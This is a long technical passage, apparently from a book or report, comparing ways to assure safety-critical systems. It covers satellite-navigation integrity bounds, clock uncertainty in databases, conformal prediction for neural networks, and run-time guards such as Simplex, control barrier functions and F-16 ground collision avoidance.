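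Constant errors of unknown sign, like that of the crooked radar mounting, violate the symmetry condition. A remedy is to use two Gaussians, one shifted left by the largest possible constant error and the other shifted right by the same amount. The constant parts then add in full, while the random parts partly cancel. Suppose nine satellites contribute equally to the sum, each with a standard deviation of 1 m and a constant error of up to 0.5 m. The random part has a standard deviation of √9 = 3 m, and the constant part can reach 4.5 m, so the protection level is 5.33 × 3 + 4.5 = 20.5 m.

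The alternative is to assume that all errors reach their bounds at once and in the worst direction. Walter, Enge and Hansen considered this when deriving the protection level formula in *A Proposed Integrity Equation for WAAS MOPS*, but rejected it because the service would almost never be available. If four satellites can each shift the calculated height by 10 m, the worst case is 40 m, which exceeds the 35 m alert limit for an approach to 200 feet. The Gaussian rule gives √(4 × 10²) = 20 m, which is 15 m below the limit.

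Engineers cannot derive the real distribution from the mathematics. Its tails are usually heavier than a Gaussian's at some distance, so they check the overbound only up to a point somewhat beyond the required risk. Data are scarce even there. In *Integrity for Non-Aviation Users*, Pullen, Walter and Enge note that a risk of 1 in 10 million per approach is equivalent to one event in 47.5 years of uninterrupted approaches, and they call it perilous to extrapolate a Gaussian that far. Hansson's point about materials applies here too, and inflating the standard deviation reduces the problem without removing it.

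### The operating record of WAAS

The FAA compares the errors at fixed receivers with their protection levels once a second. A hazardous event occurs if an error exceeds its protection level and WAAS does not correct this within 6.2 seconds. The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) reports no such event since WAAS became available to the public in August 2000. An expert review led to a redesign before the FAA approved the system for safety-critical use in 2003.

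The same report covers October to December 2025, with more than 300 million readings from 41 sites. In most places, 95% of the vertical errors were below 2 m. The largest vertical error while the 250-foot service was available was 11.13 m, at Iqaluit in northern Canada during a disturbance of the ionosphere. The protection level was then about 45 m. The error that came closest to its bound was a horizontal one at Puerto Vallarta in Mexico, which reached 38% of the protection level.

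| Site | Largest vertical error | Protection level at that moment | Availability down to 250 feet | Availability down to 200 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | 3.8 m | 26 m | 100% | 100% |
| Anchorage | 7.5 m | 37 m | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Puerto Vallarta | 7.2 m | 31 m | 97.8% | 87.2% |
| Iqaluit | 11.1 m | 45 m | 96.7% | 92.6% |

Pullen and colleagues found a similar pattern in the quarterly reports from 2004 to 2010. At the times of the largest errors, the protection levels were on average 5.4 times the vertical error and 5.2 times the horizontal one. The reports contained about 4.25 billion readings, but errors change slowly, so successive readings are nearly identical. Pullen and colleagues estimated that between 28 million and 140 million of the readings were independent.

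This is strong evidence that the bounds hold on average, but weaker evidence that they hold on every individual approach, partly because most of the receivers belong to the reference stations whose data WAAS uses to calculate its corrections and bounds. An aircraft far from any station may encounter a disturbance that none of them has measured. WAAS allows for this by widening its bounds where stations are sparse, which helps explain the lower availability at the edges of the network.

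The record is also good because WAAS withdraws its service when conditions are bad. If the measurements no longer fit the model of a quiet ionosphere, a storm detector raises the bounds enough to rule out vertical guidance but not horizontal guidance. The detector stays on for some time after the ionosphere seems to calm down. During a severe storm from 19 to 21 January 2026, aircraft in the contiguous United States and Alaska lost the precision service. According to Lawrence, the detector for extreme storms then shut down vertical guidance throughout the service area for an extended period, while approaches without vertical guidance were unaffected.

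A dependent system therefore needs another way to operate when the bound becomes too wide. The FAA keeps conventional radio landing systems at the busiest airports for use during GPS outages. But WAAS now supports 4,985 published approach procedures, compared with 1,290 for the basic category of radio landing system, and more than 179,000 aircraft carry WAAS receivers. At many small airports, pilots who lose vertical guidance must break off the approach at a greater height if they can't see the runway.

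### Clocks that report their own error

Databases that span several continents have a similar problem with time. Suppose a bank transfer finishes in Tokyo just before someone in New York asks for the balance. The database uses timestamps to order the two transactions, but if the clock in New York is 3 ms slow, the query may get the earlier timestamp and miss the transfer.

Google's solution is TrueTime, which *Spanner* (Epstein, Fikes and colleagues, 2012) introduced together with the company's worldwide database. TrueTime returns an interval, from the earliest to the latest time it could be now, instead of a single time. According to lecture slides from Princeton University, the uncertainty ε, which is half the interval's width, starts at 1 ms when a computer synchronises with a reference clock and grows by 200 microseconds per second, the worst drift that Google allows for. After 30 seconds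 it reaches 7 ms, and the computer synchronises again.

The database stamps a transaction with the latest possible time, then waits until the earliest possible time has passed that stamp before making the result visible. By then, the true time is certainly later than the stamp. Any transaction that begins afterwards receives a stamp no earlier than the true time at which it begins, so the order is right. The wait lasts about 2ε, or between 2 and 14 ms. A worse clock makes the database slower, but the order stays right as long as the interval contains the true time.

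TrueTime's bound has no stated probability. Google justifies relying on it by the fact that clocks rarely fail compared with other parts the database already depends on. In a year of Google's data, faulty processors were six times as common as faulty clocks. This standard is reasonable for a database, where many other faults could also corrupt a result, but it would not satisfy an aviation regulator.

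Similar services are now available to the public. *ClockBound*, a program from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, returns the earliest and latest possible times and a code that shows whether the clock is synchronised. A sample reading in *Democratizing and Scaling Accurate Time for Distributed Applications* (Levinson and Ridoux, 2025) has an uncertainty of 58 microseconds either way, so a database that waited out the interval would need only about 0.12 ms. AWS uses these error bounds in its Aurora DSQL database to determine which moments are definitely in the past.

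A bound has to include the error from every step between the reference clock and the program that requests the time. Amazon's servers publish an error bound, in nanoseconds, for their hardware clock, but AWS's *Compare timestamps for your Linux instances* instructs users to add the error of the software that reads this clock. Some dependent systems also refuse to work without a bound, in effect treating the error as unlimited. According to Yugabyte's *Achieving Precise Clock Synchronization on AWS*, the servers of the database YugabyteDB respond crudely, by crashing, if Amazon's time service cannot provide a bound.

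### Uncertainty wrappers for learned components

Engineers have studied the causes of satellite and clock errors for decades. They understand the errors of neural networks much less well, and the confidence scores that networks attach to their own outputs are often too high. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) proposes addressing this with a wrapper, a separate piece of software that estimates how likely the network's current output is to be wrong without examining the network's internal workings.

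The wrapper accounts for three sources of uncertainty. The network may have learned its task imperfectly, the current input may be of poor quality, or the network may be operating outside its intended conditions. For the first two, the developers list factors that could affect quality, such as rain, darkness or a dirty lens. A decision tree then sorts test cases into groups with similar error rates. For each group, the wrapper stores an upper bound on the error rate that holds with a chosen confidence.

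Suppose a network that reads traffic signs made no mistakes on 1,000 test images taken in daylight or on 200 taken in rain. If its true error rate in rain is p, the probability of 200 correct answers in a row is (1 − p)²⁰⁰. This falls to 0.1% when p is 3.4%, so the wrapper can report with 99.9% confidence that the error rate in rain is at most 3.4%. The same calculation for daylight gives 0.7%. The wrapper reports more uncertainty in rain only because the test included fewer rain images.

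To deal with the third source, the wrapper checks whether the conditions are within the intended scope, for example whether the car is in a country whose signs the network has learned. If the probability that they are is 98%, the output in daylight is correct with a probability of at least 0.993 × 0.98, or about 97%. The car's controller can then use this bound to decide whether to act on the output or slow down and wait for a clearer image.

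The bounds depend on the developers' list of factors. If a low sun causes many errors but is not on the list, the wrapper groups low-sun cases with ordinary daylight and gives them a bound that is too low.

### Conformal prediction

Wrappers bound an error rate, but when a network predicts a number, conformal prediction can put a bound around each prediction. This method, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed from the late 1990s, does not require knowing the shape of the error distribution. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, uses calibration cases kept out of the network's training.

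Suppose a network estimates the gap to the vehicle ahead from camera images, and its developers want a bound that contains the true gap in 90% of cases. They proceed as follows:

1. They run the network on 99 calibration images for which they know the true gap, and record the size of each error.
2. They sort the 99 errors and take the 90th smallest, which might be 2.4 m.
3. For each new image, the system reports the network's estimate plus or minus 2.4 m.

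The new image's error, still unknown, and the 99 calibration errors make 100 in total. If the new image comes from the same conditions as the others, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order from smallest to largest. It is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error exactly when it takes one of the first 90 places, which has probability 90/100 = 90%. Ties can only raise this probability.

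For n calibration errors and a permitted failure rate α, the bound is the kth smallest error, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The formula is equally valid for good and bad networks, but a bad network has larger errors and therefore a wider bound.

The argument assumes only that the order of the cases carries no information about their errors. The assumption fails if conditions change after calibration, for instance when the car moves from a dry region to a snowy one. Researchers have also adapted the method to text from language models, where the size of an error is harder to define.

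Without assumptions about the distribution, guaranteeing a very low failure rate requires a lot of data. With a permitted failure rate of 1 in 10 million, the method gives a finite bound only if there are at least 9,999,999 calibration errors, because with fewer, k exceeds n. WAAS can guarantee such a rate with less data only because its engineers make assumptions about the tails of the distribution and justify them with threat models.

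### From a margin to a failure probability

Some systems have hardly any past errors to learn from. Nobody can test a nuclear warhead 99 times, let alone 10 million. *Rigorous Verification, Validation, Uncertainty Quantification and Certification through Concentration-of-Measure Inequalities* (Lucas, Owhadi and Ortiz, 2008) showed how to obtain a failure probability from the ratio of margin to uncertainty that the weapons laboratories already used.

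Let M be the distance from a system's average performance to the point of failure. For each uncertain input, the engineer finds the largest change in performance that this input alone can cause, whatever the values of the others. U is the square root of the sum of the squares of these changes. If the inputs vary independently, then:

P(failure) ≤ exp(−2M²/U²)

The inequality holds whatever the distributions of the inputs, because large deviations need many independent inputs to push in the same direction at once.

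| M/U | Failure probability is at most |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 66 million |

The requirement for an aircraft approach, 1 in 10 million, would correspond to a ratio of 2.84. The table gives the ratio a meaning it lacked in the laboratories' original method, but only if U follows this definition.

The inequality is most useful when there are many inputs. Suppose 25 components can each shift a voltage by up to 1 V in either direction, and the system fails if the voltage is 20 V below average. The voltage could fall by 25 V, so a worst-case analysis cannot rule out failure. Each component can change the voltage by 2 V in total, so U is √(25 × 2²) = 10 V and M/U is 2. The probability of failure is therefore at most about 1 in 3,000.

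With few inputs, a worst-case bound can be more informative than a probabilistic one. In the National Academies' detonator example, the margin is 50 V, so failure is impossible if the stated ranges of ±5 V and ±10 V are absolute. The inequality, however, gives a U of √(10² + 20²) = 22.4 V and allows a failure probability of up to 1 in 22,000. Using the inequality also requires knowing the average performance and the largest effect of each input. Lucas and colleagues add allowances for an average estimated from a few tests and for an imperfect model, but someone still has to establish how large the effects can be.

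### Average risk and the risk in each case

A bound that holds with the promised probability on average can still fail badly for some users. Suppose 95% of a car's journeys take place by day and 5% at night. If a bound contains the true gap in 94% of cases by day but only 14% at night, its overall coverage (the proportion of cases in which it contains the true value) is still 90%. Conformal prediction permits this because its guarantee is an average over cases. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 calibration errors, the coverage a particular set achieves typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

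Walter and colleagues stress that aviation's integrity requirement applies to each aircraft individually, not to an average over the airspace. If 1 approach in 100 took place during an ionospheric storm, and the risk was 1 in 100,000 in a storm and zero otherwise, the average risk would be exactly the permitted 1 in 10 million. But passengers landing in the storm would face 100 times the permitted risk, and the authorities could have known about the storm.

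Pullen and colleagues call this stricter standard specific risk. Engineers assume that any credible fault or disturbance that someone could in principle know about is happening in its most harmful form. They average only over what is truly unpredictable, such as receiver noise. A bound must therefore hold in the worst storm the threat model allows, even if such storms are extremely rare.

Such bounds can greatly reduce how often a system is available. A related system, which serves a single airport from the ground, must protect against a 40 m error that occurs only with an unusual combination of a storm, satellite positions and timing. Pullen and colleagues estimate that its probability is almost certainly less than 1 in 10 billion per approach. The ground station still has to inflate its bounds to exclude the satellite positions that would make this error possible, so aircraft lose the service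 on many occasions when it would have been safe. Pullen and colleagues add that work on a few unusual worst cases takes time away from other dangers, such as several receivers of the same design failing together.

They recommend average risk for cars, trains and ships. Their preliminary estimate is that this could reduce horizontal protection levels from 15 to 20 m down to 6 to 8 m with the same nominal probability. Using average risk is sensible where an error causes a moderate loss and the same operator experiences both the good and bad cases. It is harder to defend for a car's emergency brake, because good coverage during the day does not protect a pedestrian who crosses the road at night.

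Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference* that no useful conformal bound can be guaranteed to hold in each individual case without further assumptions. If inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees coverage for every input must give bounds that are infinitely wide on average. For example, exactly the same image almost never occurs twice, so no amount of data can rule out a huge error for one particular image.

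The simplest way to get a guarantee for each group is to calibrate each one separately, using 99 night-time errors for the night and 99 daytime errors for the day. The developers have to choose the groups in advance and collect enough data for each. Another approach is to let the width of the bound vary with the estimated difficulty of each case. This usually makes coverage more even, but the formal guarantee still holds only on average.

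Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2025) handle overlapping groups in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* by fitting a bound that depends on chosen features of the case, instead of taking one error from a sorted list. They include the new case's unknown error in the fit. If the features are "night", "rain" and "pedestrian", the bound has the promised coverage in each of these groups. That coverage may not hold for pedestrians on rainy nights unless the developers add that combination as its own group. Ten features have 1,024 combinations, many of which will have hardly any calibration data. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) extends group guarantees to groups that depend on the true answer as well as the input, and to cases that belong only partly to a group.

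These methods narrow the gap but do not reach the aviation standard, which rests on assumptions about physics that nobody can yet make about a neural network's errors. Aviation is now trying to meet its standard with tighter bounds. The ionosphere delays signals of different frequencies by different amounts, so a receiver that uses two frequencies can measure the delay and remove nearly all of it. This would eliminate the largest term in the protection level. Lawrence expects WAAS to begin initial dual-frequency service in about 2027 and to complete it in about 2028. Simulations in the SBAS chapter suggest that, if the North American, European, Japanese and Indian systems all made this change, the area with vertical guidance down to 250 feet would grow from 11% to 31% of the Earth's surface.

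## The third view: limit the system from outside

The first two views require knowing either the full range of what the uncertain system might do or how often its errors exceed a bound. Both are hard to establish for a large neural network. The third view instead puts a guard between the system and the world. For example, a speed limiter cuts engine power at 20 m/s, no matter who or what presses the accelerator. If the guard stops every unsafe action, nobody has to show that the system behind it behaves well.

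### The case for relying on the guard alone

Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the dependability perspective and argue for it in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025). They contrast it with the trustworthiness perspective, which claims assurance for the AI component itself because of its careful training, internal restrictions and examination. The two differ in how much the safety argument relies on the component behaving well, and a pure dependability argument does not rely on it at all. Bloomfield and Rushby see merit in both and expect most designs to lie somewhere between them.

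Testing alone cannot show that critical software fails rarely enough, so engineers also rely on a nearly complete understanding of why it works. Training a neural network sets millions or billions of numerical weights, and Bloomfield and Rushby hold that nobody understands the result well enough to assure it this way. They conclude that designers should expect the network to fail sometimes and build the rest of the system to tolerate its failures. Engineers have long done the same when using commercial software of unknown quality in critical systems.

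A guard is easier to assure than the network because it only has to recognise unsafe actions, while the network has to find good ones. Driving through a city involves lanes, signs and the intentions of other drivers, but checking whether the car can still stop takes a gap, a speed and a formula. The guard also checks only the current situation, whereas a proof about the network would have to cover every situation it might meet.

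In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out that a guard does not become harder to verify when the component behind it grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when the component changes. A carmaker could retrain its driving network every week and keep the same safety argument. Hobbs and colleagues still think engineers need some confidence in the component. If a network constantly proposed dangerous actions, the guard would have to control the car most of the time.

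The argument also needs a guard with reliable information. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assuredly guarded if its guard uses no AI and engineers can assure it by conventional methods. Their example is a drone that is safe as long as it stays within a certain part of the airspace. An ordinary navigation system can locate the drone, and an ordinary guidance system can turn it back. A system is unassuredly guarded if its guard depends on machine learning, usually to perceive its surroundings. A self-driving car's guard can check a planned manoeuvre with simple physics, but it may rely on a neural network to locate pedestrians. Designers can sometimes avoid this problem by changing the task, for example by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own closed track, where it does not need sophisticated perception.

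### The Simplex architecture

Many guards follow a design called Simplex. An advanced controller does the normal work, and nobody has to verify it. A fallback is a simpler controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor decides which of the two is in charge. At each step, the system works as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state to which this command would lead by the next step.
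3. The monitor checks whether the fallback could still recover from that state.
4. If it could, the command goes through. If not, the fallback takes over immediately.

Suppose a neural network drives the car from the braking example, the fallback is full braking, and the monitor runs ten times a second. At 20 m/s, full braking stops the car in 43.3 m. If the network's command is to hold this speed, the car will travel 2 m before the next check, so the monitor accepts the command only if the gap is at least 45.3 m. If the command is to accelerate at 2 m/s², the car will travel slightly farther and be moving faster at the next check, so the gap must be at least 46.1 m. The 3 m bound on the radar's error and the 5 m margin for the brakes must be added to these distances.

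The monitor has to act while recovery is still possible, which may be well before anything looks wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit anything yet, but no controller can stop it in time.

The system also needs a rule for handing control back. If the advanced controller regains control as soon as the danger has passed, it may cause the same danger again, and control may switch rapidly between it and the fallback. Designers therefore often keep the fallback in control until the system is well within its safe limits, or until a person restores the advanced controller.

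ASTM's F3269 standard for unmanned aircraft is based on Simplex. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it was ASTM's first standard for run-time assurance, their term for this use of guards, and a second version also allows guards that correct commands instead of switching controllers. The standard allows several fallbacks, which can conflict, for example when an aircraft is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. One experimental design handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, so the aircraft may leave its airspace while avoiding the ground.

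Even the fallback does not always need to be verified in advance. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021), the fallback produces a sequence of commands, and the monitor checks that the sequence leads to a permanently safe state. The system keeps the last sequence that passed and carries it out if a later one fails. In simulations of F-16 fighter jets, this design made a safe system from two incorrect collision-avoidance controllers. However, it requires the monitor to do more work in flight and to finish in time.

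### How the region of recovery sets the advanced controller's freedom

A fallback's region of recovery is the set of states from which it can recover. For the car, this region contains every combination of gap and speed in which the gap is at least the stopping distance. The advanced controller may do anything inside the region, so a larger region gives it more freedom.

Suppose the designers want a comfortable fallback that brakes at only 3 m/s². At 20 m/s, the car then needs 76.7 m to stop instead of 43.3 m. If the gap is 43.3 m, the network may drive at no more than 14.7 m/s. A gentler fallback therefore has to intervene earlier or limit the car to a lower speed.

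Knowing the region accurately matters as much as its size, because the monitor switches too late if engineers overestimate the region and needlessly if they underestimate it. A simple formula describes the car's region, but there is none for an aircraft's. Engineers can compute an aircraft's region in advance, but the result is usually smaller than the true region. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the fallback from the current state during operation. This covers more states, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that long simulations are more sensitive to noise and model errors.

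Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, enlarge the safe region in two ways. They use several fallbacks, since an action is safe if at least one of them can recover from it. They also compute separate regions for different conditions and apply only those that could matter during the recovery. For example, a car's guard can use the stopping distance of 43.3 m only if it has correct information that the road is dry. If it has to allow for a wet road, it must use 60 m.

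### Control barrier functions

Switching from no braking to full braking is abrupt. A safety filter makes smaller corrections, which grow as the system gets closer to danger. It uses a function h(x) that assigns a number to each state x. The filter has to keep the system inside the safe set, which contains the states where h(x) ≥ 0.

For the car, a suitable function is:

h = g − v²/(2 × 6)

Here v is the speed and g is the gap that will remain in half a second, when the brakes respond to the present command. At a steady 20 m/s, h is the current gap minus 43.3 m, which is how much further the gap can safely shrink. The gap alone would not work as h because it stays positive until impact and shrinks at a rate that depends on the speed, which the brakes cannot change instantly.

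The filter limits how fast h may fall:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses α. If α is 2 per second, h may fall by at most 20 m per second when it is 10 m, and by at most 2 m per second when it is 1 m. Because the permitted rate shrinks in proportion to h, h never drops below h(0)e^(−αt), so it stays positive if it starts positive. If there is always an available command that satisfies the condition, h is a control barrier function.

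When the brakes slow the car by b, h changes at the rate −v(1 − b/6). Without braking it falls by v, and with full braking it stays constant, so full braking always satisfies the condition. The condition therefore becomes:

b ≥ 6 × (1 − αh/v)

The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the network's output. If the condition requires braking at 3 m/s² or more, the filter raises an output of 1 m/s² to 3 m/s² but leaves 4 m/s² unchanged. When it must adjust several commands, such as braking and steering, it finds the smallest overall correction by solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

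The filter knows only an estimate of h. If the radar can be wrong by up to ε, the true h may be smaller than the estimate ĥ by ε, so the condition needs an extra term:

dh/dt ≥ −αĥ + αε

This guarantees the original condition for every error within the bound. The table shows the braking the filter requires at 20 m/s when α is 2 per second.

| Estimated gap | With a perfect radar | With a radar that may be wrong by 3 m |
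|---|---|---|
| 56.3 m | None | None |
| 53.3 m | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 51.3 m | 1.2 m/s² | 3.0 m/s² |
| 48.3 m | 3.0 m/s² | 4.8 m/s² |
| 46.3 m | 4.2 m/s² | 6.0 m/s² |

Errors in speed need a similar allowance. At 20 m/s, a speed reading that is 0.5 m/s too low makes h about 2 m too large. If the radar reports its current bound, as in the second view, ε can change with each reading.

If the estimated gap suddenly drops below 46.3 m, no available braking satisfies the stricter condition. Hobbs and colleagues recommend a backup controller for such cases. Here it would brake fully, which keeps the true h from falling further, so the car remains safe if the bound is correct.

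A smaller α makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently, while a very large α makes it behave almost like a switch, intervening late and hard. In the earlier illustration, a brake that acted at 46.3 m interrupted three drivers in 100 who needed no help. The filter starts at 56.3 m and so affects 13, although some of them feel only light braking.

Researchers disagree about how smooth filters are in practice. Hobbs and colleagues recommend them because simple switching can make commands jump back and forth. Jäger and colleagues say filters can have the same problem, because small fluctuations near the edge can turn the correction on and off repeatedly. Both can be right in the car example, depending on α. At 20 m/s, a 1 m jump in the radar reading changes the required braking by 0.6 m/s² if α is 2 per second, but by up to 6 m/s² if α is 20 per second. Jäger and colleagues also point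 out that finding a valid h for a complicated system with limited controls is still an open problem.

### Automatic collision avoidance on the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16s in 2014, has the longest record of any such guard in aviation, and it supervises human pilots. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a map of the terrain. If the path, with a small buffer, touches the ground, the system carries out the manoeuvre. This is a Simplex design with the pilot as the advanced controller.

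In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. His aircraft fell from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 feet in under ten seconds, while his instructor called to him to recover. Auto GCAS then pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground, without any input from the pilot. On the third view, a guard must be able to act without help from the system it limits.

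The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Flying an intact aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, and the laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these accidents. The saves are strong evidence that the system works, since an unconscious pilot could not have recovered alone. They do not confirm the 98% estimate, because they leave out any crashes that the system failed to prevent. According to Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), the system will eventually protect more than 3,200 F-35s as well.

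The designers ranked preventing collisions third, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not act during landing or aerial refuelling. It must also not act when a subsystem it depends on has failed, because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. Pilots can interrupt a manoeuvre, choose a smaller buffer for low flying or turn the system off.

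This order makes sense because a guard can't protect pilots who have turned it off. One pilot told researchers that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to do so. A 1995 study tested when pilots would consider an intervention needless by having them dive towards the ground and recover when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers concluded that the system should act less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. The car's brake acts at 51.3 m instead of 43.3 m, which makes it 0.4 seconds early by the same measure.

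### Geofences

A geofence is a boundary that a vehicle must not cross. It suits the third view well because the guard needs only the vehicle's position, its speed and a model of how it turns or stops. A drone flying at 100 km/h and decelerating at 10 m/s² needs about 39 m to stop. If its measured position may be wrong by 15 m, the guard must act at least 54 m from the fence, plus any allowance for delay or wind.

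Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a guard that stopped a four-rotor drone from more than 100 km/h without crossing a vertical fence. They then tested the same approach on a modified F-16 in September 2024. Their guard simulates a fallback, in this case a level 180° turn, and finds how close the simulated path comes to any limit. It then sends the aircraft a weighted average of two commands:

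command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command

The weight λ is close to 0 far from the limits and rises to 1 at the edge of the region of recovery. This guard needs less computing than the filter in the braking example and can handle a more detailed model of the aircraft, but it does not search for the smallest correction.

The team flew 14 test points in five flights, and pilots tried to break the limits. In one test, the pilot spent about 25 seconds trying to roll the aircraft into the fence, but it kept flying parallel to the boundary. In another, the pilot pushed against a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a floor of 18,700 feet. The aircraft never crossed a fence or altitude limit.

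The guard kept the commanded acceleration at or below the limit of 4 g, but the aircraft's actual acceleration sometimes exceeded it by fractions of a g. Singletary and colleagues attribute the overshoot to their simplified model of the aircraft's response and say that an additional margin could eliminate it. The aircraft also bobbed when the pilot pushed against the floor, and the guard began to act relatively far above it. A firmer guard would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control. The tests are good evidence that such a guard can withstand a hostile pilot, but 14 test points provide little evidence about rare failures.

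### Simplex under deliberate faults

Jäger and colleagues tested what happens when the advanced controller fails outright. Their wheeled delivery robot had to stay within 1 m of a path, as it would on a pavement. The fallbacks were two versions of a simple path-following controller. One drove at 1 m/s and could recover from more states, and the other drove at 1.5 m/s. Computing the regions of recovery took about 100 minutes for each version.

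The researchers first used a simulation that matched their model exactly. In each of 1,000 runs per set-up, they reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds. The robot never strayed more than 0.98 m from the path, even though the monitor looked only one 0.05 s step ahead. Having both fallbacks gave the advanced controller slightly more freedom. The monitor let the robot drift 0.44 m on average before switching, compared with 0.41 m with only the slower fallback and 0.39 m with only the faster one.

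The results were very different on the real robot, where the team injected faults on circular paths of three curvatures. The table combines the results for each fallback alone and for both together.

| How far ahead the monitor looked | Interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
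| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof failed on the real robot because its model left out effects such as wheel slip and the time the motors take to respond. Having the monitor look further ahead made it switch earlier, which left a margin for these effects. But the researchers found the right value by trial and error, so the guarantee no longer rests on the proof alone. Seventy interventions without a violation give 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 4% under the same conditions. Using two fallbacks also had a drawback, since all three violations at 0.5 s occurred when both were available.

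In a final test, a neural network trained on human driving steered the robot along an urban track. The monitor looked 0.6 s ahead, and the robot stayed within 0.41 m of the path in all three runs. The guard intervened about once per run, for little more than a second at most. In the earlier circular tests, its calculations took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, within a 50 ms control cycle. Such a guard can therefore run on a small robot and leave a competent controller mostly alone. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar layer for vehicles and drones that use large pretrained models.

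### Crude and needless interventions

Critics object that simple guards have too little information to intervene well. *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out this objection for automatic emergency braking. The brake may act when the driving system was already planning to steer around the obstacle, or brake hard where slowing down earlier would have been enough. It also does not protect against many other dangers. Tests by the American Automobile Association found that the emergency brakes then on sale helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against side collisions at junctions.

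A guard can also restrict the advanced controller without ever intervening. If the driving system predicts that a safe manoeuvre would trigger the brake, it has to choose a worse one. The guard and the controller therefore need to be designed together, even though the safety argument is stronger when they are different.

Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply is to add a layer between the advanced controller and the guard, as nuclear power stations already do. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system steps in to keep it within a safe range, and a highly assured shutdown system stops it if the other two fail. The limitation system makes costly shutdowns rarer, but the safety argument depends on the shutdown system.

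In a car, the middle layer could use machine learning. Suppose the driving system identifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car hard at the last moment. A middle layer that treats every unidentified object as a possible danger could change lanes much earlier. Nobody has to prove that this layer always works, because it only needs to reduce how often the emergency brake acts. If it resolves nine out of ten cases, passengers feel a tenth as many hard stops. If it resolves only half, they feel more of them, but the brake still protects them. This assumes that the middle layer's own actions, such as changing lanes, do not create dangers that the brake cannot handle.

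Another reply is to use several specialised guards. A radar-based brake might suit city traffic, while a guard for motorways could look further ahead and reduce speed gradually. The car needs a reliable way to detect which guard applies. Bloomfield and Rushby think detecting this is simple enough for conventional software or a well-tested network.

These replies answer much of the objection when engineers can define the danger by something a simple sensor can measure, as they can for the ground, a fence or a vehicle ahead, but they do not help with other dangers. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which driverless taxis got in the way of emergency services. A taxi stopped in front of a fire engine may be inside its permitted area and unlikely to hit anything, so every simple guard described here would let it stay there.

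## The fourth view: assure the uncertain component itself

A guard needs reliable information, but a car often has no independent way to confirm what a camera image shows. Bloomfield and Rushby, who favour guards, accept that run-time checking is not always possible and give perception as their example. If a neural network misses a pedestrian, a guard that relies on the same network's map of the street will not stop the car from hitting that pedestrian.

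They describe how an Uber test car killed a woman walking a bicycle in Arizona in March 2018. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. A car travelling at 20 m/s would have been 112 m away at that point, and the car in the braking example needs only 43.3 m to stop. But the software kept switching its label for her between "vehicle", "bicycle", "other" and "unknown", so it never worked out where she was heading. A guard with a perfect formula for stopping distances would not have helped if it had taken its list of moving objects from this software.

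Widening the safety margin is a poor substitute for improving the component. If a camera's estimate of the gap could be 30 m too long, the emergency brake would have to act at 78.3 m instead of 51.3 m and would interrupt many more drivers who need no help. The fourth view therefore holds that engineers must make the component itself well behaved and show that it is.

### Computing bounds on a network's output

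A neural network is a long formula, so engineers can calculate which outputs are possible for a given range of inputs. Many networks consist of weighted sums and the function relu(z), which equals z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. Interval bound propagation calculates the lowest and highest possible value at each step. Take a tiny network:

y = relu(x₁ − x₂) + relu(x₁ + x₂)

Suppose x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and x₂ between −0.1 and 0.1. The calculation runs as follows:

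1. The lowest value of x₁ − x₂ is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the highest is 1.1 + 0.1 = 1.2.
2. The range of x₁ + x₂ is also 0.8 to 1.2.
3. Both ranges are positive, so relu changes nothing.
4. The sum therefore lies between 1.6 and 2.4.

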